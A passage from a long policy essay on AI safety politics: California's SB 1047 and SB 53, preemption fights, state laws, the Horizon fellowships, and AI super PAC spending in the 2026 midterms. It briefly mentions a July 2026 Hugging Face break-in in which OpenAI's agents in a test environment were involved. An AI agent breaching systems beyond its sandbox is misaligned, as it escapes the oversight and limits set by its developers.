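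Stating uncertainty protects the speaker's credibility if no disaster follows, as the earlier calculation showed. A probability can itself be alarming, so stating uncertainty need not weaken the message, which is the usual objection to it. Axios compares a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe to a warning from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has the same chance of ending in disaster. Nobody should invent such a number to sound precise, and a speaker who has no good estimate can still say which parts of the argument are well supported.

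A narrow claim attracts people who disagree about policy, but it lets them sign and then do nothing. A specific demand gives lawmakers something to vote on and shows the public who refused, but it loses some supporters and its details may be wrong. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single politician could actually do, much as British policymakers had asked Niel Bowerman's team in 2014. ControlAI started with a general statement in favour of binding regulation and argued for a prohibition once politicians knew the subject. This order involves more people at the start, but some may feel that the campaign has used their names for a policy they never endorsed.

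A varied group of signatories makes a warning harder to dismiss as the view of one party or profession. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement. But news coverage of such a list may concentrate on its celebrities, most of whom can't answer technical questions. The signatories may also agree on little beyond the statement's one sentence. It says a ban should last until there is "strong public buy-in" but doesn't explain how anyone would measure that, and people as far apart as Bannon and Rice might disagree as soon as a government tried to measure it.

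## California's AI safety bills, from veto to law

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against disasters. One of its three sponsoring organisations was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but a year later he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. A law has to settle details that the statement could leave open, so supporters of SB 1047 risked locking in poor rules for a young technology. They also risked provoking opponents who wanted no state rules at all.

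### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that reached the governor, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million on large-scale further training of a covered model. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, the most advanced models of the time had been trained with about a tenth as many operations.

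Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. It then had to follow the plan and publish a redacted version. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and equally serious harm from crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

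The bill required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. The bill also included whistleblower protections, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

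### Which objections the amendments answered

An early version of the bill exempted a model if its developer could show, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. People who publish open models, which anyone can download and change, feared they would have to build an off switch into every copy, so the committee also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

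The largest changes came on 15 August. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They would specify their tests before release rather than before training, because testing methods often change in the meantime.

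Many of these changes followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their safety plans contained, and the state to punish them if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It warned that detailed rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
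| Fine companies before any harm only for dishonesty, for lacking or ignoring a plan, or for an imminent catastrophe | Mostly met, though the attorney general could still seek a court order before harm occurred |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Met, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove criminal penalties for false statements to the state | Met |
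| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Met |
| Remove customer checks for computing clusters | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not met; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would now have to publish their safety plans as well as show them to the state. Compulsory audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, the date given in Plural Policy's summary of the July version.

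In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Most of the other opponents did not change their minds. Anthropic thought the bill's supporters had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, likewise blame some of the hostility on the first version, with its perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal terms. By August, companies and politicians had spent months campaigning against a version that had since been changed. The same changes would probably have won more support in February.

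### Acting before the harm is clear

Supporters argued that the bill mostly turned existing promises into law. Sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but nobody could force them to follow the frameworks. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that companies would not need the state's permission to train a model. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that over 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill. Their statement, quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), said that companies could feasibly test for severe harms. Anthropic expected that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

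The bill also broke less with existing law than either side suggested. Kohler and Klaus note that Californian developers already had a general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Without the bill, a court would decide what this duty meant for AI only after somebody had been hurt.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed the bill in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that researchers had not yet developed the tests and standards needed to carry it out, and that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She also argued that the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, which were already doing harm, and feared that companies would leave California or withhold their models there.

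The complaint about missing standards was fair, although the final bill only required companies to "consider" official guidance. The complaint about missing evidence is less useful for deciding when to legislate, because if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe, waiting for it defeats the purpose of the law. Anthropic instead concluded from the same uncertainty that legislators should act early without prescribing methods. It thought more detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, once companies knew what worked.

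Supporters added that if the bill failed, a worse one could follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it the best light-touch bill "we are ever going to get". The policy analyst Dean Ball had opposed the bill as too sweeping and suggested splitting it into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. After the veto, he worried in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that AI safety groups would ally with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners to seek much broader rules.

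### Thresholds and open models

Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The Assembly committee thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Officials could therefore change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, which would rise only with inflation. If computing prices halved, a model that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and would not be covered, even though it was just as capable.

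Further training raised a similar problem. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone else had trained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), can begin to change a model's behaviour. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer could therefore release a safe model and still be responsible for a dangerous version that someone else had made with little further training.

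Lofgren expected companies to stop publishing open models, which small firms and researchers rely on. The letter also said that "kill switches" would discourage entrepreneurs from building on AI systems, but the June amendment had already dealt with the switch for copies outside the developer's control. The objection about liability still applied. A developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially contributed to the harm, but no one knew what reasonable care would mean for a model that anybody could alter. For a sufficiently dangerous model, discouraging open release might be the law's purpose.

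### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 on 28 August (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten reports that a poll that both sides helped to word found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it.

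Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and that this could give people "a false sense of security". He also thought it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

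The gap behind the first objection was real, but closing it would have meant regulating small developers, which many opponents feared. The second objection makes more sense for harms such as biased hiring than for the use of a model to make a weapon, since a terrorist group won't register as a high-risk user. *Astral Codex Ten* suggests that Newsom was really responding to wealthy technology investors who had supported him, but its account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill and doesn't prove this. The law Newsom signed a year later leaves out even more small developers, which is some reason to doubt that model size decided the veto.

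Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a replacement for SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Li had criticised the bill in *Fortune*, where Bengio (2024) published a reply. Her criticism made it harder for the bill's opponents to dismiss the group's advice as the work of activists.

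*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's new bill, includes advice from the group's June 2025 report. The group told legislators to concentrate on the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. It compared AI companies, which know most about their own models, with tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cancer, and recommended that the state require AI companies to disclose risks and report incidents. The group also wanted ways to change both the level of a threshold and what it measures.

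SB 53 followed much of this advice. In July the committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million and annual audits starting in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits and set the revenue threshold for the main duties at $500 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
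|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with the company choosing its own standards |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a public report with each new model |
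| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and advisers | Protects mainly employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Customer checks | Required for large computing clusters | None |
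| Maximum fine | 10% of computing costs for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | An agency, with the new board's approval | The legislature, after yearly advice from officials |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

### A patched bill and a weaker one

SB 53 fixed several problems with SB 1047. Companies can improve their safety methods without waiting for officials to update a rule. A small firm with one expensive model has fewer duties, and developers of open models don't face new liability for what other people do with their models. The law still gives the public information that companies could previously withhold or misstate.

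SB 53 also dropped the provisions most likely to stop a reckless company. A developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Anthropic had warned about this in its August 2024 letter, saying that transparency alone would leave public disapproval as the only pressure on a company with poor safeguards. The fines add little pressure, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more.

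Whether SB 53 counts as a patch therefore depends on how SB 1047 would have helped. SB 53 kept most of the benefit if companies mainly needed to be honest about precautions they were already taking, but lost most of it if some companies would take adequate precautions only under threat of liability.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 doesn't settle the question. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and did not prevent the break-in. SB 1047's release ban would not have applied, because it exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were in a test environment. But SB 1047's requirements for cybersecurity, audits and a stronger safety plan might have helped.

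### What the lost year cost

The delay probably did less harm than the weakening of the bill. SB 1047's main fines would have applied only to violations from 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. During 2025, developers would have had to publish safety plans, protect their models and report incidents, and the attorney general could have gone to court to stop a dangerous release. Several leading companies already had voluntary plans, and nobody has identified a catastrophe in 2025 that the bill would have prevented.

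California also gained something from the wait, because the working group collected evidence and the new bill met less resistance. It passed its first Senate vote in 2025 by 37 to 0. Unlike the wait, the loss of audits and liability has no end date. SB 53 could make a stronger law easier to pass by getting companies used to regulation, or harder by letting legislators feel they had dealt with the problem.

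### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate version tied this moratorium to federal broadband funding. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, partly because the moratorium threatened laws protecting children and performers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

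Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to that year's defence bill and failed again. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told officials to list burdensome state laws and consider withholding some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The White House's recommendations, published in March 2026, would prevent states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. By early December Congress had not passed such a law.

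All of this may partly be a backlash against SB 1047. Investors and AI companies learned from the fight over the bill that a single state could come close to regulating them, and they gained practice in working together. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken America's lead in technology, and supporters of preemption later made the same argument. Opponents also complained in 2024 that state rules would overlap and intrude on national security, which is a federal responsibility.

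Most of the pressure for federal preemption would probably have existed without SB 1047. Companies that operate nationally usually prefer one federal rule to 50 state ones, especially if the federal rule is weak. State legislators introduced around 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the session in which he vetoed SB 1047. The executive order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by AI systems. SB 1047 never became law, so Congress had no need to override it. The bill plausibly made the campaign for preemption earlier and better organised, but there is little sign that the campaign depended on it.

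Even a small effect could matter when choosing how ambitious a bill to propose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad law is worth 100 units and has a 30% chance of passing, while a narrow one is worth 40 and has an 80% chance. If the broad bill fails, there is a 60% chance that a narrow law worth 36 follows a year later. The broad bill is then worth 30 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 36, or about 45, compared with 32 for the narrow one. But if a federal ban on state laws would do 100 units of harm, and the fight over the broad bill makes such a ban 10 percentage points more likely, the broad bill's advantage shrinks from 13 units to 3. At 20 points, the narrow bill is better. The example shows that a failed bill can be worthwhile if a good replacement follows, as long as the fight over it doesn't make a federal ban much more likely.

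### New York, Illinois and Congress

The federal campaign did not stop other states. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, it would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban, lower the fines and bring the rest close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Wiener and the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, both later ran for Congress.

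Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a provision that California had dropped. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than the California committee had proposed for SB 53. California's narrower law has therefore become a model that other states copy and sometimes strengthen. This mild form of lock-in could be useful, because similar state laws weaken the complaint that companies face 50 different sets of rules.

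Congress is considering stricter measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow officials to block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
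| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Some supporters of SB 1047 predicted that a harsher law would follow if the bill failed. California's next law was not harsher. The MONITOR Act fits the prediction better because it includes an approval system, which SB 1047 did not. But the security incidents of 2026 and the rapid progress of AI explain the change in Congress better than the veto does, so stricter proposals would probably have appeared even if Newsom had signed the bill.

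### Patches in the design of a statute

A threshold that officials can update reduces the danger that a law will soon cover the wrong models. SB 1047 gave this power to an agency, which could have acted within a year. Under SB 53, officials make recommendations and leave the decision to legislators, who are more accountable but slower and easier for companies to lobby. Anthropic had asked that SB 1047 allow the agency only to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models as people learned more. That limit would protect small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its powers, but it would not help if cheaper models became dangerous. As a compromise, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition for well-funded companies at the frontier, but required the attorney general to ask the legislature before including anyone else.

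A review date makes officials re-examine the whole law, including parts that no choice of threshold could fix. For AI rules, a review after two or three years would match Anthropic's estimate of how long the industry needed to learn which safety practices work. Reviews take up officials' time, and a legislature can ignore the results. A law can make the legislature less likely to ignore them by requiring an independent report before the review and a public response to that report.

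A sunset clause, like the five-year expiry clause in the earlier campaign example, goes further. The time limit has to suit the subject. The proposed federal moratorium would have expired after ten years, but that limit offers little protection when the capabilities of AI models change within months. A legislature could also let only the most uncertain provisions expire. If audits turned out to be useless paperwork, for example, they could lapse while whistleblower protections continued. However, companies may delay spending on compliance with a rule they expect to expire.

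Legislators can also require disclosure first and add prohibitions later. Companies would then reveal what they test and which incidents occur, so a later ban could rest on better evidence, and auditors would have time to learn the work. But a dangerous model may appear during the first stage. A statute could reduce this risk by stating in advance what would trigger the next stage. For instance, a company could automatically be required to secure a model and delay its release if the company's own tests showed that the model could give expert help in making a biological weapon. Such a trigger would give companies a reason to test less thoroughly, so outsiders would need to check the tests.

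## Fellowships, campaign money and the 2026 US midterms

Whether bills like SB 1047 become law depends on who holds office and who advises them. Some people worried about the long-term future have therefore paid for election advertising and the salaries of advisers in Congress. This spending can make AI safety or pandemic prevention look like the private project of a few rich donors, and voters and politicians may oppose it because they distrust those donors.

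### Carrick Flynn's campaign

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, mainly hoping to work on preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave $13 million to the political committee Protect Our Future, which spent $11.3 million supporting Flynn. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections* quotes an analyst who put the committee's spending at several times the previous record for one group in a single House primary.

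Flynn came second of nine candidates, with about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a post by a supporter, notes that opponents and a local news outlet attacked the cryptocurrency money, Flynn's inexperience and his record of voting in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. They ignored effective altruism, although Flynn had worked abroad for years and published on superintelligent AI. Two major articles about his link to the movement were mostly positive.

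A local Democratic organiser replied that Flynn's supporters had little idea how the campaign looked in Oregon. Records showed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family donating to Flynn, compared with more than 750 donating to Salinas. The organiser put the cost of the campaign at $1,200 per vote. When Flynn seemed to be losing, Protect Our Future also ran attack advertisements, one of which presented a drug company's $250 gift as if it had financed Salinas's campaign. The organiser thought such claims made government look corrupt, which was at odds with Flynn's aim of having government prepare for pandemics.

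Ian David Moss concluded soon afterwards that the race had hardly politicised longtermism, and tentatively suggested that most people don't find the wish to help others polarising. About six months after the primary, FTX collapsed. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison (Yáñez-Richards, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026). According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), effective altruism had grown steadily until the collapse, and the scandal damaged it badly.

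The collapse doesn't refute Moss's claim, because it made the movement look dishonest or naive rather than partisan. But it shows that a few quiet months were too short a test. Flynn's opponents had attacked his donor rather than his ideas, and the donor turned out to be the real weakness. If Flynn had won, the best-known effective altruist in Congress would have owed his seat to a man later convicted of fraud, which would have made the damage worse. Most of the damage would have happened without the campaign, however, because Bankman-Fried was already the public face of the movement.

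### Advisers in congressional offices

In the same year, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship to place people with technical training in government. The aim was to help offices that had few people who understood AI and might otherwise rely on company lobbyists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, now runs the fellowship. The Horizon Fellowship's 2027 terms offer one or two years of funding for full-time work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries.

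The programme reached a much larger audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Three worked on AI or biosecurity for senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require AI companies to obtain licences.

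Some critics repeated the worry that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation. They also objected to conflicts of interest in the fellowship itself. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, had given $30 million to OpenAI. A licensing system might protect both companies from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

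Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that strict rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most and leave small ones alone. The rules would spare small companies with less dangerous systems, but a licensing requirement could still stop a newcomer from building a frontier model. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the Anthropic investment to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI and did not direct them to particular offices.

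Two details weakened these replies. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. A RAND researcher had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and then asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was unfinished, and people in Washington often circulate private drafts, but the request made the word "hidden" easier to believe.

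Effective altruists reacted partly defensively. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* accused Politico of a history of bad faith but thought funders' closeness to AI companies deserved discussion. The commenter cited a claim that some institutions avoided funding public campaigns for an AI pause because they feared losing influence inside the companies.

The harm to reputation is easier to trace than the fellows' effect on the law, if there was one. The senators' offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows, and without Horizon the offices might have hired fellows from similar programmes such as TechCongress.

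### How opponents used the charge

In 2023, most of the critics Politico quoted feared that the network would serve large AI companies. Two years later, allies of President Trump cited many of the same funding links to accuse the network of trying to cripple those companies. These accusations are hard to reconcile, but in both cases the funding made the network's motives look suspicious.

Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former defence official who accused Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, of deliberately placing people with his views in government. The article drew on a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that even fairly junior government jobs could be very influential. RAND replied that he simply encouraged talented young people to enter public service.

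The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* then renewed the criticism of Horizon. By its count, the institute had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, which makes a partisan plot seem unlikely. Horizon again said that host offices decide what fellows do.

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and others. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure of more than $1 billion for this funding to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, expected AI to do more good than harm. The two countries differ in too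 many ways for this to show much. The student writer Matthew Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears these donors emphasise.

The charge also affected Humans First, a group that tried to reach conservatives and presented itself as a nonpartisan movement for AI regulation. The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded the group and called it a front for effective altruism. Sacks and Elon Musk spread the story. A month later, Humans First appointed a veteran Republican activist as chair and decided to work only with conservatives, while its progressive staff left to form their own organisation, The Dossier also reported. The group had included both sides to avoid partisanship but split along party lines, though it may have had other reasons for the change.

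By September 2026 the government itself was attacking effective altruism. A White House memo called the movement "globalist" and sectarian, and the Defense Department published the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, connects this hostility to its warnings about AI. He lists the events that preceded the attacks: the Hugging Face break-in, the resignation of an Anthropic employee who feared human extinction, and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. An administration that wanted rapid AI growth would probably have rejected those warnings regardless of who funded AI safety research, but the funding links let it attack the people giving the warnings without answering their arguments.

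The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how far such reasoning can go. It traces the jobs, donations and funders of supporters of the July 2026 petition on pacing AI research, and alleges that the effort was planned in advance. These links show that the organisers belonged to a small community, but they don't explain why 1,300 employees of competing companies signed.

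### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future, which wanted a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million in 2024 to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes the method as running ads on whatever issues local voters care about, often without mentioning AI.

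Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, responded to Leading the Future with Public First, a network that supports stricter oversight. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others that began well before either network existed. It quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who had once been "freaked out" by advanced AI but no longer saw a case for cracking down. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Lieu proposed an AI "kill switch" law.

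| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million together); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic (about half the total), with other AI safety donors |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
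| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports how much donors gave Leading the Future, Scripps News reports the totals raised, and NDTV Profit reports the spending and results. Public First, which advocates regulation, raised less than Leading the Future but spent more. Both networks spent less than Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

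Both networks spent mainly on primaries. Matt Sledge examined federal records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures, reporting that $50.7 million went to primaries and only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Sledge thinks the networks pulled back when they saw how much voters disliked data centres and AI.

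### Why the win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. The difference mostly reflects which races the groups chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI.

If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help and the other eight each had a 30% chance, about 41 would be expected to win anyway. If six of Public First's 17 candidates each had a 95% chance and the other 11 each had a 40% chance, about 10 would be expected to win. These probabilities are invented, but they show that both records are compatible with the advertising having no effect.

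The close races went badly for the industry. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points, even though Leading the Future and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million on her campaign. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes the race as the committees' largest bet of the general election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but this includes cryptocurrency committees, which spent far more than the AI networks. Democrats also did well almost everywhere, so a network that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose however good its advertisements were.

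Candidates who win may not do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. But a network can gain influence without changing an election result, because members of Congress may take its calls out of gratitude or avoid introducing a bill out of fear. Since blocking a law is much easier than passing one, a little access to many members in safe seats could help the industry more than a few dramatic victories.

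### Bores and Wiener

Leading the Future set out to frighten people. It targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's work for those authorities.

In June 2026 Micah Lasher beat Alex Bores by about 39% to 35%. Published figures for AI money in the race range from about $1 million to more than $27 million because they cover different groups and dates. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the fullest breakdown.

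| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | Leading the Future's early attacks on Bores | Los Angeles Times |
| Over $8 million | Leading the Future's spending over the whole race | Transformer |
| Over $13 million | Support for Bores from Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic super PAC | Transformer |
| $15 million | Public First's support for Bores, as reported in November | NDTV Profit |
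| Over $19 million | All pro-safety super PACs supporting Bores | Transformer |
| Over $27 million | AI super PACs on both sides | Transformer |

The gap between $13 million and $15 million probably comes from later reports or spending by other parts of Public First. The gap between $15 million and $19 million is mostly money from two independent committees, one belonging to the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen and the other funded by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. These totals all exclude the $10 million or more that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher.

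That last sum is one reason to doubt that the AI industry defeated Bores. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor. When Leading the Future entered the race, betting market odds put Lasher's chance of winning at 61% and Bores's at 10%. The day before the vote, they were 68% and 31%. Both men's chances had risen as the field narrowed, but Bores's share of their combined chance had grown from about 14% to 31%. The attacks had given him national publicity and attracted money to his side. Nobody can separate those effects from the damage the advertisements did, or tell how much the $19 million helped.

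Leading the Future gained little from the result. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

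Lasher's remark also shows a risk for Bores's backers. Bores had written a safety law before either network existed, but by the end of the campaign his opponent could describe support for him as serving one company's interest. Public First's money helped Bores answer the attacks, but it also made that description plausible.

The threat to other candidates may also have been weaker than it looked. A budget of $125 million would pay for about 15 such attacks at $8 million each, far too few to punish every supporter of regulation, so the strategy worked only if other candidates feared being next. Bores was the only candidate the network had opposed by June, and his narrow defeat did not make supporting regulation look like a sure way to lose.

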